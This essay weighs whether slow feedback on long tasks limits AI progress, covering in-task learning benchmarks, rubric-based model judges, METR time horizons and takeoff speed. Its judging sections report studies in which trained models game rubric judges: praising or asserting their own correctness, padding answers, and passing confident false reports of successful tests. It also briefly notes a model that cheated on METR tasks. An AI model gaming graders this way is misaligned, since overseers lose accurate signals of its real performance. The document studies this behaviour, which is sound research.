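Agents may need less training on long tasks if they can learn while doing them. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, measures such learning on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work, optimisation and games. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task. The agents work for at least 12 hours. They test their own work and submit it to a judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The model's weights don't change, so the agent can keep what it learns only in its context or files.

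Claude Opus 4.8 reached an average score of 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12. These are each run's best scores so far, so they can't fall. The average over many tasks closely followed the curve

score = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / time)^β)

The midpoint is the time at which the agent reaches half of its ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β is 1, the agent reaches two-thirds of its ceiling at twice the midpoint time and 80% at four times. Progress on single tasks was much less regular, with long stalls and sudden jumps.

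To check whether a rising best score just meant that the agent had more chances to get lucky, the ByteDance team gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from continuing its earlier work instead of starting over.

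Newer models also learn faster during a task. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The team's trend line through the leading models shows this improvement doubling about every three months.

In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, about once every three minutes. Only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but they helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent received feedback throughout the task, even though a training algorithm that used only the final score would have treated it as one slow episode.

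These results are good evidence that an agent can improve at a particular long task without practising it. It can learn from short tasks how to test its work, keep changes that help and undo those that don't. But the ByteDance team chose tasks with frequent, informative feedback and room to keep improving. An agent can't improve its work 27 times in an afternoon if it has to wait a month for customer feedback.

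### When the parts have to fit together

Some decisions are hard to score on a short task because their effects show only when the parts are combined. Suppose one agent writes the booking system for a London clinic and stores appointments in local time, while another writes the reminders and assumes the times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Each part passes its own tests, but from late March to late October, when British clocks are an hour ahead of UTC, every reminder goes out an hour late. Training each agent on its own part would reward both for work that fails when combined.

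Developers can often catch this kind of mistake by connecting rough versions of the parts on the first day and testing them together. The whole app then gets a score before the agents have filled in the details.

Machine learning experiments can be harder to split up. Two changes may each improve a model on their own but make it worse when combined. Testing ten changes one at a time takes ten runs, but testing every combination takes 1,024. Researchers can test some combinations in small models, but, as with single changes, the results may be different in a large model.

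Decisions about how to divide the work are the hardest to practise separately. If an agent plans the clinic's app around a single branch, the plan will be wrong even if every later task goes well. Similarly, every experiment in a research project can be sound without any of them answering the question. An experienced programmer or researcher might notice the problem by reading the plan, long before the project ends. To give an agent that feedback during training, developers need a way to judge thousands of plans almost as well as an expert can.

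## Using models to judge long work

Language models can read thousands of plans a day, which experts can't. A model could also score a two-day software project minutes after the agent finishes, without a year's wait to see whether anybody can still change the code. The agent still needs two days to do the work, so a judge removes only the wait afterwards, which is by far the longer one for the clinic's app and for most research.

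AI companies already train models this way. According to Barber and Denain, the companies usually grade practice tasks automatically, for example with tests or with a model that checks the work against a list of criteria.

### From a rubric to a reward

Developers call that list a *rubric*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label for its importance. The small model then wrote 16 answers, and a judge checked them against the rubric. In one version, the reward was

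reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

with a weight of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A rubric for the clinic's app might have two essential criteria, that patients can book appointments and that they can't open one another's records. It might also have an important one, that the code doesn't assume a single branch, and an optional one about documentation. An app that meets all of these except the one about branches gets 2.3/3, or 0.77. The algorithm then compares the attempts in a group as usual.

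Another version, in which the judge read the rubric but gave one overall mark, did best. It raised the model's score on held-out medical questions to 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric. The score was only 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers, so part of the benefit came from those answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the small model's gain may have come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. But the small model also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences don't affect the score.

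### Reading, running and predicting

The simplest judge only reads the finished work, which is fast but misses a lot. For example, it can't see a spreadsheet's charts if it gets only the text, or the formulas if it gets only a picture. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its judge a sandbox where it can look at each page and run code to inspect the files. A judge like this could try to book an appointment at the clinic instead of trusting the agent's description of its work.

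Other judges predict later results, as the models trained to predict test reports, citations and experimental outcomes did.

A model judge can replace a wait of several months only by predicting the outcome. It can test whether the app works today by running it, but that won't show whether patients will find the app confusing or what the clinic will ask for next year. Predictions are also the hardest verdicts to check, because somebody has to wait for the outcome to see whether the judge was right.

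### How often judges agree with experts

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) did this for professional work such as legal documents and sales forecasts, using tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. The judge chose the better of two pieces of work. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with one another (70.8%), though neither rate is high.

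Singh and colleagues built a judge that agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria. The judging was much easier because an expert had already solved each task and written the correct values into the rubric. Preparing each task took the expert three to eight hours. With these rubrics, the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time.

Three benchmarks test how accurately models judge research work. *PaperBench* (2025) covers attempts to reproduce machine learning papers, *Idea2Plan* (2025) covers plans for research projects, and *ResearchRubrics* (2025) covers reports by agents that gather and summarise sources. All three measure accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes bad work or fails good work.

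| Source | Work judged | Sample | Judge compared with experts | Experts compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional tasks, better of two | 208 tasks | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% agreement |
| Singh and colleagues | Professional tasks, answers in the rubric | 50 tasks | 96.2% agreement | 99.8% agreement |
| *PaperBench* | Reproductions of papers | 5 papers | F1 of 0.83 | – |
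| *Idea2Plan* | Research plans | 30 plans | F1 of 0.94 | 88.4% agreement |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Research reports | Reports from 3 agents | F1 of 0.72–0.76 | At least 12–17 points higher |

Results on code are mixed. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model judge disagreed with the human consensus on 25 of 115 code changes, and in 22 of those cases it accepted a change that people rejected. The human reviewers had also disagreed at first about 14 of the 22. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), model judges counted the quality problems in 100 changes, and their counts correlated with those of two experienced programmers at 0.40 to 0.68.

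When experts disagree, a model judge can still come close to their average opinion. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three human graders gave the same mark to only three of 20 statements. Yet across 59 evaluations, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by average human mark.

All of these studies compare the judge with experts' opinions of the work, not with what happened to it afterwards. A judge that agreed perfectly with the experts in the study by Si and colleagues would have been just as poor as they were at predicting which research ideas would turn out well.

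### Why a few wrong passes matter

The judges of research plans and of code changes both tended to be too lenient, which matters most when good work is rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a hard project and only 10 are good. A judge that passes 90% of good work and 5% of bad work would pass 9 of the good attempts and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only about 15% of the attempts it rewards would be good. Yet it would judge about 95% of the attempts correctly, which would look excellent in a study of agreement with experts.

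The same judge would be far more useful on easier work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers considered 57 of an agent's 244 code changes (23%) acceptable. At that success rate, about 85% of the attempts the judge passed would be good.

As with proxy experiments, random errors do less harm than consistent ones, such as passing every attempt that uses a particular trick. Suppose 20 of the bad attempts end with a confident, false report of successful tests, and the judge passes all of them. It passes only 3% of the other bad attempts, so its overall error rate is still about 5%. After each round, developers train the model to produce each kind of attempt in proportion to how often it passed.

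| Round of training | Attempts the judge passes | Attempts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 94% | 28% |
| 3 | 97% | 27% |
| 10 | 99% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 6% |

At first the model really improves, because training removes most of the ordinary bad attempts. Then the trick slowly replaces good work, because the trick passes every time and good work passes only 90% of the time. Developers who watched only the judge's score would see it rise throughout.

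### Judges' scores that rise on their own

Several teams have seen the same pattern in actual training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's scores on those answers climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240, and by step 600 the model was worse than it had been at the peak. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell 22 points from their peak.

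The team reduced the problem by hiding a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. The science model then finished at about 53%, compared with 46% without the change, though it still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the judge had only recently begun to mark as met and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. During training on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge.

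But even the stronger judge couldn't compensate for what the rubrics left out. When the three leading models graded medical answers with the rubric, they rated the trained model's answer higher on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they rated the untrained model's answer higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding faults. A rubric for the clinic's app would probably have the same weakness, since it is easier to list the features an app needs than everything that could be wrong with it.

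In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a judge to see whether a model would learn to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for irrelevant features, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In one run, the model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training and 36.1 after training with a bonus for praising its own answers. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. Models tended to learn to exploit a flaw sooner when the irrelevant feature already appeared often in good answers, which is also when developers are least likely to notice the problem.

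This kind of boasting can also appear when nobody has planted a flaw. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models whose answers got credit for containing statements that they were correct. In one model's training, all eight answers in a group got full marks 41.2% of the time, so the rubric score no longer distinguished them.

Yang's and Mahmoud's teams got their more reliable scores from stronger models, not from people. Mahmoud's team had checked its three models against medical and science experts, but all the judges could share some blind spots. There is therefore less direct evidence than these results suggest that people's ratings stay flat while a judge's rise, largely because having people grade every stage of training is slow and expensive.

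### Whether judging is easier than doing

Training with a judge can still work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a goal from each, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A copy of the model from before this training then graded the plans. The grader could train a model to write better plans than its own because only the grader saw the requirements.

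After about 120 training steps, the copy's scores kept rising, but a stronger model's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans had more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the weaker judge, so the team used the version from step 100. Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with the untrained model's for 100 goals, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, but the experts' preference is good evidence that training with a model as judge can produce real improvement if developers stop in time.

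The advantage came from papers whose authors had already solved the problem. Nobody has such a list of requirements for an open question, so a judge may have to work out what a good answer looks like, which can be as hard as answering the question.

Greenblatt sees models' weakness at judging their own work as a difference of degree that is shrinking. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he adds the condition that the judgment must stay correct even while training pushes the model to score well on it. He calls this *robust self-verification*.

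The results from Mahmoud and colleagues mostly support him. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger judge did, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Training with the stronger judge also reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half. Better judges seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

However, the models in these experiments were much weaker than the best available judges. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to grade it, so human experts would have to do those checks, according to Goel and colleagues. Agents also improve alongside judges. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based judge agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which they think is partly because models favour their own answers. The reliability of model judges therefore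 depends on whether they get better at spotting bad work faster than agents get better at making it look good.

### How many real outcomes a judge needs

Developers can correct a judge by checking a small number of its verdicts against what really happened. If a trick that fools the judge appears in 30% of the attempts it passes, following up nine of those attempts gives a 96% chance of finding at least one example. Following up about 100 shows what share of the passes were deserved, to within ten percentage points. A rarer trick that appears in 1% of passes needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

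The checks have to be repeated because training keeps changing what the agent does. In the experiments described here, the judge often became unreliable after one or two hundred steps. Suppose developers train an agent for 1,000 steps, with 64 attempts in each, and check the real outcomes of 100 attempts after every 100 steps. They need real outcomes for 1,000 of the 64,000 attempts, or less than 2%.

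They can wait for all 100 outcomes in a check at once, but they have to run the ten checks one after another because each tests a newly trained agent.

| Wait for a real outcome | Waiting, with real outcomes for every update | Waiting, with a judge and ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 19 years | 10 weeks |
| 30 days | 82 years | 10 months |
| One year | 1,000 years | 10 years |

These figures leave out the time the agent spends working. A judge reduces the waiting a hundredfold, which makes it practical to train on outcomes that take a month. Outcomes that take a year are still too slow if the judge needs ten checks. Ten is a guess, because the experiments used small models that wrote short answers. Long projects may need more checks or fewer.

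Developers could also keep training while they wait for the result of a check, and go back to an earlier version of the model if the result is bad. They would risk wasting computation, but they wouldn't lose a year waiting. When a check exposes a trick, they can add a criterion against it to the rubric, which improves the judge for every later model.

Tasks with quick, certain results can provide some of the correction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions graded with rubrics worked better than training on either alone. But correct answers to the checkable problems don't show whether the judge is right about the open-ended ones.

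Research directions are the hardest case because they produce so few outcomes to check. A company that makes 20 large research bets a year and learns after three years whether each was worthwhile would need about eight years to collect 100 outcomes. By then it would have replaced both the agent and the judge many times.

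## Whether progress slowed as tasks grew longer

The last premise in the argument for a slowdown is that computing power and efficiency can't grow fast enough to make up for the resources long episodes require. If this were already true, progress should have slowed as models moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take a working day. METR's time horizons are the best public record of that shift.

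### Time horizons from 2023 to 2026

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, to the time people need for them. The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the same curve.

The first three rows of the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though METR has since lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% value is the lower limit in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the 80% value comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

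| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
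| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | About 4 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated it at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR also found that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks.

A rough calculation from the table indicates that progress was at least as fast between one hour and half a day as it had been below an hour. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 23 months, doubling about every five and a half months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 12-fold in a year, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time in that year was five months.

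A reanalysis of METR's data makes the later growth look more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range.

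The 80% horizons are less regular. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. This is weak evidence that models were attempting longer tasks without becoming more reliable, because the interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 minutes to nearly three hours, and Mythos Preview later reached an 80% horizon of about four hours.

Even a forecaster who expected rapid progress was too cautious. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she notes that Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours in February, already half her year-end forecast. She doesn't take that estimate literally, but it was far above what the long-run trend implied for that month.

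### Where the measurements run out

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. The larger set used since January 2026 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

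With only 31 long tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% on them could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68% by chance. If a model solves most of these tasks, its horizon is beyond the longest ones in the set, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

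In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

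METR's record therefore shows no slowdown up to tasks of about 16 hours, but it provides much less evidence about tasks that take people weeks. It also measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents often finish them much faster. Models' time horizons may grow from one hour to 12 while their training episodes become only slightly longer. If so, the record hardly tests the argument about slow feedback.

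A better test would use pairs of tasks that take a person equally long but take an agent very different amounts of time. Rewriting a large program might take a person eight hours and an agent 20 minutes. Tuning a model that needs six hours to train might also take a person eight hours, but an agent would need at least six. If models kept improving on the first kind of task and stalled on the second, progress would be slowing on tasks that take agents a long time, and agents' speed on other tasks would be hiding it.

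### What companies see in their own work

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their employees' actual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares agents' results in March and October 2026. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was about as fast on the longer tasks, with a gain of 22 percentage points compared with 23.

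Employees choose which tasks to hand over, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff started to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents handle well.

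Naam draws a much less optimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that last about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of these 80% horizons are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted.

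Some of the difference arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam's gap is larger than tenfold, and he attributes it to benchmarks leaving out the messiness of real work.

Long episodes can't explain an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because developers can easily run practice tasks of that length thousands of times. Agents that fail a fifth of such short tasks probably lack background knowledge or clear instructions, or face work that is hard to score. Naam's figures are strong evidence that METR's horizons don't measure how long a job an employee can hand to an agent, but weak evidence that task length itself is slowing progress.

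Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up. METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's broader range for the true speedup was 1.3 to 3. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of easily checked tasks, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

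The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, so it is weak evidence of how fast the world's best models improve.

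Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

### A gain that companies can't repeat

Patel's second reason for expecting a slowdown was that companies couldn't keep multiplying the computation they used for reinforcement learning. That growth in computation may also explain why the slowdown hasn't come yet. On this view, long episodes were already inefficient, but reinforcement learning was such a small share of training that companies could compensate by using more computation.

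Estimates from 2025 suggest that AI companies could have afforded much more expensive attempts at each training task. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a long attempt at a software task cost $0.10 to $1, and that a company might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task. At the top of both ranges, training on 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million. He thought Anthropic might spend about $6 billion that year. If each attempt cost ten times as much, this training would cost $100 million, less than 2% of that budget.

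Ord has argued that the returns to this growth were poor. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed them rising with more thinking per answer. Thinking 100 times as long raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

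Ord concludes that reinforcement learning mainly helps models make good use of longer reasoning. If so, users pay for that reasoning each time they use the model, and progress should slow once companies can no longer afford to keep expanding the training quickly.

The clearest evidence for this explanation would be a slowdown that begins when reinforcement learning reaches about half of training computation. Companies don't publish that share, but if Sutskever was right that they had already passed half by November 2025, the explanation looks weaker, because horizons grew quickly for at least several months afterwards.

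### More efficient training and better tasks

Epoch AI doubts that Ord's estimate will hold. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each chart has only a few points. The return to extra training also depends on the method. In another study that used much less computation, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently at first, because reinforcement learning cost so little.

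Using models has also become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs across tasks fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

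Cheaper attempts also make training cheaper, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. If the cost falls tenfold each year, developers could make episodes ten times as long each year for the same money. But Epoch AI's figure applies to tasks that models can already do, while long training runs involve tasks at the limit of their ability. Epoch AI also notes that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

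Models also seem to be getting better at tasks without written reasoning, which weakens Ord's claim that the gains come mainly from thinking for longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's model probably has a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without first working through the problem in text. The researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks.

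If efficiency explains why progress didn't slow, a company should be able to match an older model's results on long tasks with far less training computation. Companies could easily test this, but they haven't published such comparisons.

Greenblatt gives more credit to better practice tasks. He thinks they produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and he expected them to keep doing so. But he argued against predictions of a sudden jump once companies bought really good ones. In his view, steady progress already depends on a series of such improvements and would have slowed without them. His explanation would gain support if two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation on better and worse tasks, differed in ability as much as successive generations of models do.

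Greenblatt and Goedecke disagree about how regular progress is. Goedecke writes that "lightning strikes", meaning silly bugs and clever ideas, matter far more in AI development than any gradual trend. He gives the example of autumn 2025, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly became reliable at complex tasks. Greenblatt replies, in effect, that many such events add up to a fairly straight line. He also doubts that fixing mistakes can help as much as Goedecke suggests. He argues that a company whose largest runs keep failing can train at a quarter of the size until it solves the problem, so he finds it hard to imagine a gain of more than fourfold, which he estimates is equivalent to about half a year of progress.

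Greenblatt's view fits the years up to 2025 well. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so his view fits that year less well if METR is right about Anthropic.

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. One way to test these explanations would be to compare companies whose inputs grew equally fast but whose researchers relied on AI to different degrees.

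### Comparing kinds of work

If easy repetition drives progress, AI should improve fastest at programming and mathematics, more slowly at using ordinary websites, and most slowly at robotics and choosing research directions. METR's November results partly fit this order. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are quick to attempt and easy to repeat, so the difficulty of scoring them seems to matter more than how long an attempt takes.

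These results show how good the models are now, but not how fast they are improving. If models caught up on such tasks as quickly as they did on programming, the difficulty of scoring would only have delayed progress. METR will have to repeat the tests on later models to find out.

OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work doesn't follow the predicted order.

| Task at OpenAI | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
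| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code for running models, which should be easy to practise because a program can measure whether the code works and how fast it is. They did best at monitoring training runs, which can involve days of waiting. The likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Monitoring a run mostly requires noticing when a number looks wrong, while code that serves millions of users has to fit into a large system that the agent may not know. Difficulty can easily outweigh the effect of practice on these scores.

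Computer use has lacked both easy repetition and a large stock of recorded examples, so either could explain slow progress there. To separate the two causes, developers could have one agent practice in exact copies of office programs and train another on the same number of recorded sessions. If practice in the copies helped much more, the lack of repetition would be the better explanation.

How a benchmark awards points can also distort comparisons between domains. Suppose an agent gets each step of an office task right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It finishes 60% of ten-step tasks and gets through an average of 76% of their steps. On 100-step tasks, it still gets through an average of 19% of the steps but finishes fewer than 1% of the tasks. Its work would look weak but useful if the benchmark gave partial credit, but an almost complete failure if only finished tasks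 counted. Programming benchmarks usually count only full passes, so a fair comparison has to score computer use that way too.

Robotics is also a poor test of cheap repetition alone, because robots now learn partly from recordings of human work.

### If computing power grows more slowly

All of this progress happened while AI companies were rapidly adding computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if that growth slowed. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computation. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the two sources of progress grow in proportion to computing power, which gives

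future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

For example, suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months while computing power quadrupled every year. If computing power then only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 14 months. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about four and a half years instead of a little over two.

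Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, which implied slower growth from about 2028. The company would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the growth would happen after the slowdown.

The researchers checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models used the same methods but different amounts of computation. The horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest language models. The researchers call this evidence limited.

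The model also assumes that research labour, human or AI, doesn't limit progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But they assumed that horizons and computing power had both grown at constant rates since 2019. METR's later estimates show horizons growing faster since 2024, and at Anthropic the recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power. If AI systems now do a useful share of the research, slower growth in computing power might delay progress less than the formula predicts.

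Longer episodes would push the result in the other direction. The ratio in the formula comes from years when most training episodes were short. It will fall if longer episodes make each doubling of the horizon require more computation than the last. If horizon growth slowed more than growth in computing power did, that would be the first clear sign that slow feedback had become a limit.

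## What follows for the speed of takeoff

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Slow feedback could affect takeoff speed by making AI systems slow to learn how to do research. It could also slow the research they then do, because even an excellent AI researcher has to wait for its experiments to finish.

Slow learning would mostly delay the start of a takeoff. If an agent needed 1,000 updates on month-long projects to learn good judgment, training would take about ten years, even if updates continued while the projects ran. But a company would have to do this only once. It could then run as many copies of the agent as its chips allowed and train later models to imitate it, whereas every human student has to learn research from the beginning. Waiting for experiments, by contrast, would slow each generation of AI researchers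 as they built the next.

### An explosion in software alone

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The modern version is the *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which a company's supply of chips stays the same. AI systems find a more efficient algorithm, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which find the next improvement sooner.

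The main obstacle to a fast takeoff is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of AI research, and the first one takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. In this example, progress speeds up only if each improvement needs less than twice as much research as the last.

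In this example, research speeds up exactly as much as the AI researchers do. That won't happen if they spend much of their time waiting for results.

### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a team needs ten days for each experiment. It spends five days planning, writing code and interpreting results, and five days waiting for a model to train. If AI agents do the team's part ten times as fast, each experiment takes 5.5 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if they did it instantly, each experiment would still take five days.

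In general, if waiting takes up a share f of the cycle and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 100 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

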